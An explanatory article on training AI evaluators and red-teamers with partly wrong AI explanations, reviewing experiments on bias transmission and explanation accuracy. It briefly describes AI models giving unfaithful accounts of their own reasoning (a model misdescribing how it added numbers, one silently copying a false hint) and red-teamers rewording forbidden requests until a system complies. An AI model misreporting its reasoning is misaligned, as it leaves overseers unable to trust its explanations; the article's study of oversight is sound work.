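# Training human overseers with imperfect AI explanations before deployment

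## What does it mean to train an overseer on imperfect AI explanations?

Training an overseer on imperfect AI explanations means that a person who will later check AI systems first practises on an AI's answers and stated reasons, some of which are wrong. For example, a trainee at a company that tests language models might spend two afternoons reading eighty AI-written physics answers with their working. The trainee marks each answer as right or wrong and its working as sound or unsound. After each one, an instructor gives the correct result and points to the line where the working failed, if it did. Three weeks later, the trainee works through new problems without the AI or the instructor, including some of a kind that never came up in practice.

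The training is meant to help the trainee do better than before, but the trainee may also have learned and retained some of the AI's bad physics along with the good. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) raises that possibility for people who learn to identify things with an AI's help. A non-expert who sees a wrong explanation could learn something false about, say, a species of bird.

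### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person responsible for judging an AI system's outputs or behaviour. The trainee above is becoming an evaluator, an overseer who judges whether the outputs they are given are correct or acceptable. A red-teamer is an overseer who has to come up with inputs or situations in which the system fails, for example by repeatedly rewording a forbidden request until the system complies.

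*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems that may outperform them, describes an evaluator who sees the output of a system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." In one of its two studies, participants read long answers from a GPT-4 model and searched the web to check them. This is ordinary work for an evaluator, but it is awkward because trusting the system is usually the right thing to do.

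Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. "Deliberate" means that particular people must be assigned to the job and trained for it. In their account, whether overseers catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. Training affects only capability, so even an overseer who learns to spot every error can't protect anyone without the power to stop the system.

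European law will soon require some training of this sort. In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". *Article 14* adds that these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The rules apply to the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of recent changes to the Act by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) uses the term "epistemic access" for the knowledge of a system that an overseer needs to make informed decisions, and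 finds this requirement in both articles. Neither article specifies how overseers should acquire this knowledge.

### Four ways an explanation can go wrong

An AI's explanation can take several forms. A language model may write out a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to its answer. An image classifier may come with a heatmap that highlights the parts of the picture behind its decision, or a few similar pictures for comparison. An explanation is imperfect if it is wrong about the task, about how the AI decided, or both.

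An AI can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) describes a physics question about a violin with a mute on its bridge, which asked in part whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. An AI answered "down", which is correct because the mute adds mass and so lowers the frequency. But the AI had argued from a decrease in an amplitude, which was not the quantity in question. Checking only conclusions misses every error of this kind. These errors are also hard for learners to catch, because seeing the answer confirmed gives them a reason to accept the faulty explanation.

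A wrong verdict can also come with a persuasive reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine an AI calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It correctly finds that the third side is 13 cm. But if the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the AI may copy it and answer 32 cm instead of 30, and a reader who has accepted five correct steps may overlook the error in the sixth. Few evaluators would miss such a simple mistake, but errors are harder to catch when the AI knows more than the evaluator. For such cases, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) warns of subtle errors, misleading arguments and selective evidence.

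An AI's stated reasons can also misdescribe how it decided. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"). When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That description explains arithmetic correctly, but it would lead an overseer to look in the wrong place for this AI's mistakes.

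The usual word for what is missing in the addition example is faithfulness. For Barez and colleagues an explanation is faithful if it names all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. They split this into four conditions:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer really depends on the stated reasoning.
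- The reasoning leaves out nothing critical.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject.

They are less strict about the last condition because an AI can itself reason badly. For example, an AI might diagnose pneumonia from the hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray and openly report doing so. Its explanation would accurately describe how it reached the diagnosis, but the reasoning would be medically unsound. The field's terminology makes this easy to miss. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, follows common usage in calling an explanation "correct" when it matches the AI's own reasoning, but such an explanation can still teach something false about the task.

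Finally, an AI can repeat an error on one type of case. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) start from the fact that an AI's performance varies between subgroups of cases. Suppose a classifier for satellite images, one of the areas they work with, is reliable over farmland and cities but labels every frozen lake as cloud, each time citing the bright, even texture. Any one of those explanations looks like an ordinary slip, and the pattern appears only across cases. Because a person sees the same error each time, this flaw seems the most likely to produce bias transmission, in which a person keeps repeating an AI's systematic error after the AI has gone. It is also the most useful flaw for an overseer to learn about, because a person who has noticed the pattern knows where to look next time.

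One explanation can have several of these faults. The AI that copied "32 cm" reached a wrong verdict, and if it never mentioned the hint, it also misdescribed how it reached that verdict.

### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

A trainee can learn both a task model, which is their own understanding of which features of a case decide the right answer, and a model of the AI, which is their understanding of how the AI decides and where it fails.

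*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) expresses the distinction mathematically. For a case X, let f(X) be the right answer and g(X) the AI's answer. The AI's error, z(X), is 1 when f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 when they agree. A person has only approximations of f, g and z, and each can be good or bad independently of the others. The task model is the person's approximation of f. The model of the AI is their approximation of g and, to the extent that they know where the AI tends to err, of z.

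An evaluator with a good task model but no model of the AI can judge any answer by solving the problem from scratch, though this is slow, and the evaluator can't tell which answers deserve the effort. An evaluator with a good model of the AI but no task model may know that the AI often gets unit conversions wrong, and so suspect each one, without being able to tell whether a particular conversion is wrong. Being certain that the AI is wrong would reveal the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but on an open question it would only rule out the AI's answer. Red-teamers need a model of the AI to decide where to probe and a task model to recognise failures.

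There is another reason to keep the two apart. Most explanations derive from g, the AI's own way of deciding. Chen and colleagues prove that such explanations can improve a person's grasp of g, but not of f or z unless the person brings some intuitions about the task. For example, a heatmap over a prostate scan might highlight a dark patch. A viewer who knows where the prostate lies can see that the patch is outside it and reject the AI's diagnosis. Anyone else learns only what the AI looked at. Beginners are short of these intuitions, which suggests, though the theorem does not prove it, that they will need outcome feedback, meaning reliable information after each judgment about what the right answer was.

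### The experiment that could tell

The standard way to measure what people retain from such practice is to test them without the AI before and after it. Between the tests, different groups practise with correct AI explanations, flawed ones, verdicts without reasons, or no AI at all. The post-test uses new cases. Baer and colleagues mention an experiment on recognising architectural styles that tested people on their own after they had worked with an AI.

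The same training result can be reported as a loss or a gain, depending on the comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone scores 50% on the pre-test. On the post-test, people who practised with flawed explanations score 60%, those who practised with correct explanations score 68%, and those who practised with no AI score 55%. The group with flawed explanations then did eight points worse than the group with correct ones, but five points better than the group with no AI.

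Experiments of this kind can measure performance during practice with the AI's help, unaided performance immediately afterwards, and unaided performance after a delay on new kinds of cases. The last matters most for an overseer, and the assisted score is a poor guide to it. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a trainee who accepts all its answers scores 85% but may have learned nothing. This is overreliance, which means accepting AI output that the person should have rejected. Another trainee who challenges every explanation and wrongly overrules a few good ones might score 80% but may learn much more. The bird study by Spitzer and colleagues asked people to classify pictures alone and then again with the AI's advice and explanation. This two-phase design can show how explanations affect decisions, but it doesn't test what people retain later.

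Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in knowledge or behaviour that a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying it in situations that do not simply match the training. Soderstrom and Bjork give the example of a newcomer to a city who learns the route to work by taking the bus every day, though nobody can tell until the newcomer drives. Conversely, easy practice can produce good scores that do not last.

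An immediate post-test is therefore better than the assisted score because it removes the AI, but the practice cases are still fresh and the test cases usually resemble them. On the job, an overseer will face a new model with failures nobody has catalogued, months after the course ended. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI relies mostly on set-ups that do not help people learn, so the question of whether learning lasts does not arise in much of that literature.

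This design has two limitations when applied to oversight. First, an unaided post-test measures the trainee's model of the task but reveals almost nothing about their model of the AI. Measuring the latter requires asking people to predict the AI's answers, as Baer and colleagues did. Their participants made twenty practice predictions, seeing the AI's actual classification after each, and then twenty more without seeing it. Second, the design assumes a list of cases with one right answer each, as in bird identification. Evaluators sometimes work under such conditions, but red-teamers rarely do. A fair test for red-teamers might give them a fixed number of hours with an unfamiliar system and count the distinct failures they find.

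### What practice has that live use lacks

In a practice phase, errors have no outside consequences and an instructor can supply correct answers. In live use, meaning work on real cases with the AI present, correct answers are often unavailable. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that experiments on debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, have mostly used questions with established answers, whereas some of the tasks that matter have no answer known to the judge or the debaters. An evaluator who approves a wrong output on such a task may never find out, and so can't learn from the mistake.

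Trainers can supply correct answers for verdicts much more easily than for reasons, though. Yeadon and colleagues took their physics problems from a well-known benchmark and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of the 99 they reviewed closely. They then had physicists and, separately, a pair of AI models mark the first false step in each solution. When the physicists and the AI pair both named a step, they picked the same one only about half the time. Trainers who want to tell people which reasons were wrong should expect similar problems and plan for them.

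Practice also lets the trainer choose the cases. In live use, a good AI may make so few errors that an evaluator goes days without seeing one, and the errors come in no useful order. In practice sessions, the trainer can add planted errors, which are known mistakes mixed into the AI's outputs to train or test the people checking them. The trainer can also show a frozen lake next to a real cloud, or save one type of case for the final test. This presumably has a drawback, since a trainee who has found a mistake in every third explanation may start work expecting far more errors than there are.

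Mistakes made during training also don't harm other people. A trainee who approves an answer with a dangerous drug dose is corrected, whereas the same approval in a hospital could lead to a patient receiving that dose. But trainees can still carry uncorrected false beliefs into their work, and correcting only the verdict can leave the belief behind it in place. For example, a trainee who is told that "down" was the right answer about the violin can still believe the argument from amplitude.

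## Do people who practise with a flawed AI come out worse at the task?

Sometimes they do, and it seems to matter whether the AI gets its verdicts wrong or only its reasons. In one experiment, people who practised with an AI that gave false reasons for correct verdicts ended up better at the task than people who practised without AI. In another, people who practised with an AI that always misjudged one type of case kept making the same mistake after the AI was removed, while people who had worked alone rarely made it. Nobody in either experiment found out during the main task which of the AI's outputs were wrong, so in that respect both resemble live use more than a practice phase with an instructor.

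### False reasons for true verdicts

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people in the United States sort photographs of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone first read a correct description of each style and classified six photographs alone. They then classified twelve more. Forty people had no AI, forty saw an AI's verdict on each photograph, forty saw the verdict with a correct explanation, and forty saw the verdict with a wrong explanation. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without AI and wrote down what they knew about each style. The session took about 15 minutes.

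The AI's verdicts were always right. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the two- or three-sentence explanations. An earlier version of *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt for the wrong explanations. In it, the researchers told the model that they wanted to study how false explanations mislead people, and asked for an explanation that used real elements of the picture but did not fit the verdict. For example, the AI might correctly identify a Georgian house but point to its soaring vertical lines, which are a mark of Art Deco. The violin problem also paired a right answer with a bad argument, but in this study the researchers asked for the bad argument.

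| Help during practice | Before | During practice | After | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 60.83 | 51.25 | 57.20 |
| Verdict only | 52 | 87.92 | 65.42 | 62.38 |
| Verdict and correct explanation | 59 | 92.50 | 72.50 | 60.00 |
| Verdict and wrong explanation | 52 | 86.04 | 63.33 | 54.58 |

All figures are percentages. The first three columns give average accuracy (guessing would score 33%), and the last gives a mark for the written descriptions. The scores before practice come from subtracting each group's reported gain from its score afterwards.

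On the unaided post-test, people who had practised with wrong explanations scored 63.33%. This was nine points below those given correct explanations, two points below those who saw only verdicts, and twelve points above those who had no AI.

### Were these people impaired?

Spitzer and colleagues write in their results section that the data do not support their hypothesis that wrong explanations reduce people's ability to do the task alone. This is a better guide than their abstract, which reports "impaired procedural knowledge", by which they mean a reduction in that ability.

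The comparison with correct explanations is the most favourable to the claim. Its reported p-value is .085, meaning that if the two kinds of explanation taught equally well, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about one time in twelve. Without the correction for making three comparisons, the value is .043. Readers could disagree about which value to use, but the 95% interval implied by the reported statistics is more informative. It runs from about 20 points worse with wrong explanations to about one point better, so they may have done serious damage compared with correct ones, or none.

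The people who got correct explanations had also scored almost seven points higher on the pre-test than those who got wrong ones, before anyone had seen the AI, so most of the nine-point gap at the end was there at the start. This was presumably luck, since the groups were random and their pre-test scores did not differ significantly. People with correct explanations improved by 13.7 points and people with wrong ones by 11.2, and Spitzer and colleagues report a p-value of .97 for the difference between those gains. Comparing gains is also imperfect, because a pre-test of six photographs is a noisy baseline. Adjusting the final scores for the pre-test scores would probably put the harm between two and a half and nine points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for workload, trust and similar factors, but not for the pre-test.

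People who practised with wrong explanations did, however, score higher than people who practised with no AI. This is easy to miss in the published test because the researchers predicted harm and tested only for harm, so they reported no significant difference, with a p-value of .986. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means there was a large gap in the opposite direction, and a two-sided test would give about .03. The study's regression put people with wrong explanations 11.7 points above people with no AI (p = .025), while a stricter comparison of gains gave p = .061. The evidence for this advantage over no AI is not overwhelming, but it is somewhat better than the evidence that practice with wrong explanations fell short of practice with correct ones.

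Spitzer and colleagues also argue for impairment on the grounds that scores fell when the AI was removed. People given wrong explanations dropped from 86.04% to 63.33%, nearly 23 points. But people who had seen only the AI's verdicts dropped by almost as much, and people given correct explanations dropped by 20. Since assisted scores include the AI's help, the drop measures how much help people lost. It can't show that they knew less than before, and all three groups that had used the AI did better afterwards than on the pre-test. Even people without AI fell by almost ten points, possibly because everyone could reopen the style descriptions during the twelve practice photographs but had no support in the post-test.

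Whether the wrong explanations did harm therefore depends on the decision being made. For a company choosing between an imperfect AI and no AI for its trainees, the relevant comparison is with people who had no AI, and the flawed practice helped relative to them. If the company already has the AI and is deciding whether to pay experts to correct its explanations first, the relevant comparison is with people who saw correct explanations. If it is deciding whether to show explanations at all, the comparison is with people who saw only verdicts, who scored about two points higher, a difference well within chance.

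### Could they say why?

The written descriptions are the best evidence that wrong explanations had a lasting effect. Participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 5 against the correct descriptions. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human coders. People who had seen wrong explanations averaged 54.58% of the maximum, the lowest of the four groups. People who had seen verdicts alone averaged 62.38%, and this difference remained significant after correction (p = .046). The two groups were about equally good at naming a style, but the group that had seen wrong explanations was worse at describing what defines it.

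An evaluator who has to judge an AI's working as well as its answer needs this second ability. But the result is too weak to rely on. The difference between wrong explanations and no AI was under three points and not significant. The difference between wrong and correct explanations was also not significant after correction. People who read correct explanations scored slightly lower than people who read none, which is odd if the content of the explanations caused the differences in marks. The marks also depended partly on how well people remembered the text everyone read at the start. One participant wrote that Art Nouveau "draws inspiration for nature in lines and form", which is close to the opening words of the description the researchers had supplied.

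### How true labels can teach in spite of false reasons

People who saw wrong explanations most likely improved because they also saw twelve correctly labelled photographs. A person who sees four buildings labelled "Georgian", four labelled "Art Deco" and four labelled "Art Nouveau" can pick up what each group has in common, even if the accompanying explanations are wrong. The scores fit this account well. People who saw only the labels improved by 13.8 points, almost the same as people who also read correct explanations. If the labels alone could produce the whole gain, the explanations, right or wrong, would have made little difference.

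The set-up also gave people some protection against the false reasons, because they had read correct descriptions and could look at them again while the AI was explaining itself. Someone told that a house was Georgian because of its flowing curves could check and find that Georgian buildings are strictly symmetrical. The false reasons may also have been too inconsistent to teach learners any single false rule. GPT-4o borrowed features from either of the two wrong styles, depending on the picture, so one Georgian house might get an Art Deco reason and the next an Art Nouveau one. Nobody has tested whether this inconsistency protects learners, but the question becomes important when the errors form a pattern.

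People do not seem to have simply ignored the explanations. Those given wrong explanations reported a heavier workload and rejected the AI's verdict on 14% of photographs, against 7.5% for those given correct ones, though both groups rated their trust in the AI about the same. An overseer should be willing to reject a verdict when the reasons for it do not make sense, but in this experiment doing so could only lower their scores, because the verdict was always right.

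These results rest on a test of only six photographs. Each one is worth about 17 percentage points, so the nine-point gap between wrong and correct explanations is about half a photograph per person. The test came minutes after practice and used the same three styles, so it doesn't measure retention and is weak evidence about transfer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that longer exposure could entrench the misunderstandings, but these could equally fade from memory faster than the labels. Each person also saw either all correct or all wrong explanations, whereas a real system would mix the two.

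Other experiments often cited alongside this one measured performance while people still had the AI's help, so they don't show what people retain once it is removed. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. In one, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but said the remaining words were colours when they were names of flowers. Students solved fewer puzzles when a correct answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one, and they were about as confident in both cases. Morrison and colleagues (2024), whose work Spitzer and colleagues summarise, found that wrong explanations misled people without expertise in identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues' own bird study also measured performance with the AI present.

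### An AI that always gets the same thing wrong

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested what happens when the verdicts themselves are systematically wrong. They asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease, Lindsay syndrome, from invented tissue samples. Each sample was a square of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells. In the version described here, the patient had the disease if most cells were dark and did not if most were light. The researchers also used a version with the colours reversed.

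The students learned this correct rule first and had to get at least five of six practice samples right before going on. Half of them then classified 60 samples with an AI's verdict displayed above each one, and the other half classified the same kinds of samples without the AI. The AI gave no reasons. It was right on 50 samples and wrong on the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light. Under the rule, such patients are healthy, but the AI labelled them all "positive". None of these errors came in the first ten samples, so the AI could look reliable at first. Nobody told the students whether their answers on the 60 samples were right. Finally, everyone classified 25 more samples without the AI, including five with exactly equal numbers of dark and light cells.

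Students got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong with the AI's help, while students working alone got 1% wrong. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 26% and 1%. The students who had used the AI kept repeating its error, even though the correct rule fits in one sentence and they had shown they could apply it. This is bias transmission, and the harm appears here against the most demanding comparison, people who had no AI at all.

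The equally mixed samples had no right answer. Students who had used the AI put 76% of them in the category the AI had wrongly chosen for the 40/60 samples, compared with 39% for students who had worked alone. Vicente and colleagues call this bias generalisation, the spread of a learned error to similar cases.

The AI's answers help explain that spread. Across the 60 samples, it called samples healthy if they had 30% dark cells or fewer and diseased if they had 40% or more, as though the cut-off for disease were around 35% instead of 50%. A student who absorbed that cut-off would call every equally mixed sample diseased. So the result supports the view that students had learned something like a rule, and had not merely memorised the look of certain pictures. It does not show how widely they would apply such a rule, because the mixed samples sat between two types that the AI had called diseased,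 and nobody tested the students on another kind of tissue or another disease.

On the remaining samples, where the AI had been right, students who had used it did slightly better. Their error rate was close to zero both with the AI and afterwards, while students working alone had error rates of 1% and then 2%. Vicente and colleagues read this as a small training benefit. The difference is statistically significant by their test, but the test seems to treat each judgment as if it came from a different person. In the last phase, 2% amounts to roughly a dozen mistakes among 43 students, and one or two inattentive people could have made most of them. This matters much less for a gap as large as 26% against 1%.

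A training provider that looked only at overall accuracy could miss the damage. Leaving out the mixed samples, students who had used the AI got about 93% of the final set right, which looks competent, while those who had worked alone got about 98%. Most of the AI users' errors were on the one type of case that the AI always gets wrong.

### Does bias transmission hold up?

People who practise with a flawed AI have repeatedly done worse afterwards, though mostly in studies from one laboratory using one task. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already run the tissue experiment with psychology students and people recruited online. In their second experiment, which had 199 participants, those with the AI misclassified 35% of the critical samples while they had its help and 18% after it was removed. People without AI misclassified about 5% throughout.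 Individual scores varied widely around the 18%, which suggests that some people adopted the error heavily and many did not adopt it at all.

In the third experiment, some of the 197 participants worked with the AI first and then alone, and the others did the reverse. Those who began with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong with its help and then 33% wrong alone. Those who began alone got 7% wrong, then 37% wrong with the AI. So in the second half of the experiment, people working alone made the AI's mistake almost as often as people who were shown its wrong verdict.

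Vicente and Matute had hoped that working alone first would protect people from the AI's bad advice, but it did not. This suggests that a good understanding of the task may not be enough. The participants had just repeatedly told 40/60 samples from 60/40 ones on their own, yet many seem to have stopped checking once the AI's verdict was on the screen.

There are two possible explanations for why people keep making the error after the AI is gone. They may need time to start looking carefully again after growing used to following advice, or they may have learned a new rule. If they only need time, bias transmission would be temporary, and a few warm-up cases might cure it. Vicente and Matute lean towards the second explanation, because errors in the third experiment did not fall significantly after the AI was removed and because the bias spread to the mixed samples. The first reason is weak,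 since a fall that misses significance may still be real, and errors dropped by about half in the second experiment. The spread to mixed samples is better evidence. In these experiments the unaided phase directly followed the assisted one. A test a week later would help to separate the two explanations, and Vicente and colleagues call for a test after a gap.

Evidence from outside the tissue task is thinner. In Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. Vicente and colleagues cite this research as further evidence that people take on an AI's bias. Glickman and Sharot also ran a version without AI, in which participants saw other people's judgments on 100 groups of faces and then judged ten new groups alone. They called 54.8% of the new groups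 sad, and the researchers concluded that learning from other humans had not amplified the original slight lean towards "sad". So the effect may depend on a feature of AI advice, such as its consistency, that a mix of human opinions lacks.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which practising clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the model was relying on. A case study can't establish that the AI caused the change, but this one suggests that the question is worth asking about experienced people as well as students.

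### Warnings help a little

None of these experiments told people, case by case, that the AI had just been wrong. The closest seems to be a 2026 study in which Vicente and Matute warned people in advance. Using the tissue task again, they told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others the equivalent, that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about accuracy. After the AI was removed, the three groups misclassified 7%, 13% and 19% of the critical samples, but these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the students told "20% wrong" and those told nothing, late in the assisted phase.

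A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes worked better in a second experiment, with 198 people. When they later worked without the AI, people who had read the warning got 13 to 14% of the critical samples wrong, while people who had not read it got 24 to 31% wrong. The rates within each group varied with whether the AI's error was a false alarm or a missed case. The overall benefit of the warning was significant, but it made no clear difference to the mixed samples, so there is no evidence that it stopped the error from spreading. In a third experiment, people who had done the AI-assisted task with a warning still made more errors than people who had worked without the AI.

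Warnings of this sort probably can't help much, because they tell people that the AI makes mistakes, which many already knew. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had noticed errors. In the first experiment of 2026, students who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong about 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. Their estimate was good, but they followed the AI's bad advice more than anyone else. They knew roughly how often the AI failed, but apparently not where.

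### Why the two experiments came out differently

The obvious difference between the architecture AI and the tissue AI is the accuracy of their labels. The architecture AI labelled every photograph correctly, so anyone who learned from the labels learned the right thing. The tissue AI mislabelled one type of sample and gave no reasons that a student might have found suspicious. False labels may well be more dangerous to a learner than false reasons.

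But the errors also differed in consistency. The false reasons about buildings varied, while the false verdicts about tissue all erred in the same direction. To separate the effect of consistency from the effect of getting the reason or the verdict wrong, an experiment would have to vary them independently, for instance with an AI that names every building correctly but always gives the same false reason. If that AI always cited tall windows as the reason a house is Georgian, trainees might do perfectly well on a post-test full of tall-windowed Georgian houses and then fail on the first one with small windows. The architecture experiment doesn't rule this out.

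The participants also differed in initial skill. People sorting buildings began at a little over 50% accuracy, so they could gain a lot from any source of correct labels. The medical students could already do the task almost perfectly, so they had almost nothing to learn from the AI and could get much worse. This difference alone could explain part of the contrast in results. A novice who knew nothing about tissue samples might get better at the task overall after practising with the same biased AI, since five-sixths of its verdicts were right, while still adopting its one mistake and getting worse on that type of case.

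That combination is worrying in people who will oversee AI systems. Neither experiment asked anyone to judge whether an AI's output was acceptable, so applying the results to oversight is an inference. If it holds, an evaluator who had learned an AI's systematic error would approve the outputs that most needed rejecting, while still scoring well on average. A red-teamer with the same error might make the system fail and not record it, because the answer would look right. For example, both would mistake frozen lakes for cloud if they had learned that error from a satellite classifier.

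A trainer would most like to know whether correcting mistakes promptly prevents this, but Spitzer and colleagues did not test corrective feedback, which they list as a possible remedy. Correction should be easy in the tissue task. A student who hears "this one was negative, count the colours again" after the first few 40/60 samples can fall back on the correct rule and see clearly where the AI fails. Correction may work less well for a subtler error, and psychologists have found that false information can keep influencing people after they learn it is false.

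## How accurate must an explanation be before people learn from it?

Nobody has established a minimum accuracy, but it may be higher than one would guess. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, people given explanations that were 70% accurate predicted an AI's verdicts barely better than chance. Even with perfectly accurate explanations, more than half of people scored below 80% on the test.

Many real explanations are partly right, unlike the false reasons in the architecture experiment, which were deliberately wrong. A heatmap might cover most of a tumour and some of the healthy tissue beside it. Baer and colleagues therefore treated accuracy, meaning how closely an explanation matches the AI's own reasoning, as a matter of degree and tested four levels of it. They say no earlier experiment had done this.

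### A task that nobody could solve from experience

Baer and colleagues asked 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to predict whether an AI would label a curve "A" or "B". Each curve had 200 points and combined a random walk, which is a line that wanders up and down in small random steps, with a single bump, 30 points long, at a random position. The bump was a peak in every A curve and a valley in every B curve. The labels followed this rule, with no real AI involved. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes the software that adds the two parts and records where the bump is.

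The random walk had peaks and valleys about the same size as the bump, so people couldn't tell from the curve alone which one determined the label. A heatmap laid over the curve showed them where to look, but its position was unrelated to the label, so they still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

People looking at photographs or scans can often use prior knowledge to dismiss a bad highlight. But nobody has prior intuitions about which part of an unlabelled curve puts it in class A, so anyone who reliably beat chance must have learned something from the heatmaps and the feedback.

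To make a heatmap less accurate, the researchers slid the highlight left or right at random. The highlight was centred on the bump in the 100% condition, while in the 70% condition it covered about 21 of the bump's 30 points and nine irrelevant ones next to it. All the heatmaps had the same amount of noise and smoothing, so they looked equally convincing. Each person saw only one level of accuracy. They made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, and the heatmap stayed on the screen throughout.

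This way of testing a person's model of the AI is based on the idea that an explanation is useful insofar as it lets someone reproduce the AI's behaviour on new inputs, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) puts it.

### How much accuracy mattered

| Overlap between highlight and bump | People | Average test score | People who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
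| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Baer and colleagues had planned five comparisons in advance:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 |
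| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 |

The researchers had also decided beforehand that a loss of ten points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. They tested each comparison for any loss, and for whether they could rule out a loss of ten points or more. Between 85% and 100% accuracy, they did not detect a loss, but they could not rule out one of that size. Heatmaps that are 15% off may therefore do no harm, or they may lead a learner to make three extra mistakes in 20. The groups were too small to show which, partly because individual scores varied so much at these two levels.

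Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% accuracy, below which further errors make no difference. The averages support this only weakly. The 70% group scored just 4.4 points above guessing, so the 55% group had little room to score lower without falling below guessing. The decline between 100% and 70% also looks steady. A straight line between those two scores would put the 85% group at 61.7%, and it scored 62.5%. A gradual decline that stops once people are guessing would fit these averages about as well as a threshold.

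### Fewer people learned the rule

The individual scores are stronger evidence for the threshold. With fully accurate heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others scored close to 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. So the less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who did well, rather than lowering everyone's score by a few points.

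This makes sense if people either discover the rule or don't. Someone who notices that highlighted peaks go with A can use that on every later curve, while someone who hasn't noticed can only guess. The practice scores fit this explanation. The running average of the 100% group was clearly above chance by the seventh curve, while the other groups' averages never got clearly above it. If a misplaced highlight mainly makes people less likely to discover the rule on any given curve, more practice might have helped some of them find it, but everyone stopped at 20 curves.

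An average score can therefore mislead a trainer. A class of trainee evaluators that averages 62% may include some people who understand the AI well and others who have learned nothing about it, and the two groups would need different help.

### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using. About a quarter of the 100% group and a third of the 85% group named peaks and valleys. Almost nobody in the other two groups did.

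Of the 14 people in the 100% group who named the right feature, 12 scored at least 80%. Another 11 people in that group scored at least 80% without naming it. Nine of them named something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two named no pattern at all. These 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, or they may have been following a different rule that happened to work on these curves. Baer and colleagues can't tell which, and they point out that abstract shapes are hard to describe in a sentence or two.

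Overseers who can't explain how they recognize bad outputs could still flag them, but couldn't tell engineers what to fix. If an overseer had learned a wrong rule, they would do well until they met a case where the right rule led to a different judgment.

The 85% group had the opposite problem. Seventeen people named the right feature, but only eight of them scored at least 80%. Baer and colleagues suspect that this is partly noise, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. These people may also have known the rule but been unable to apply it consistently, because their heatmaps were also misplaced during the test. The study would have needed to give everyone accurate heatmaps for the test to separate failure to learn the rule from difficulty applying it. At 70% and 55%, though, so few people could name the feature that most probably never learned the rule.

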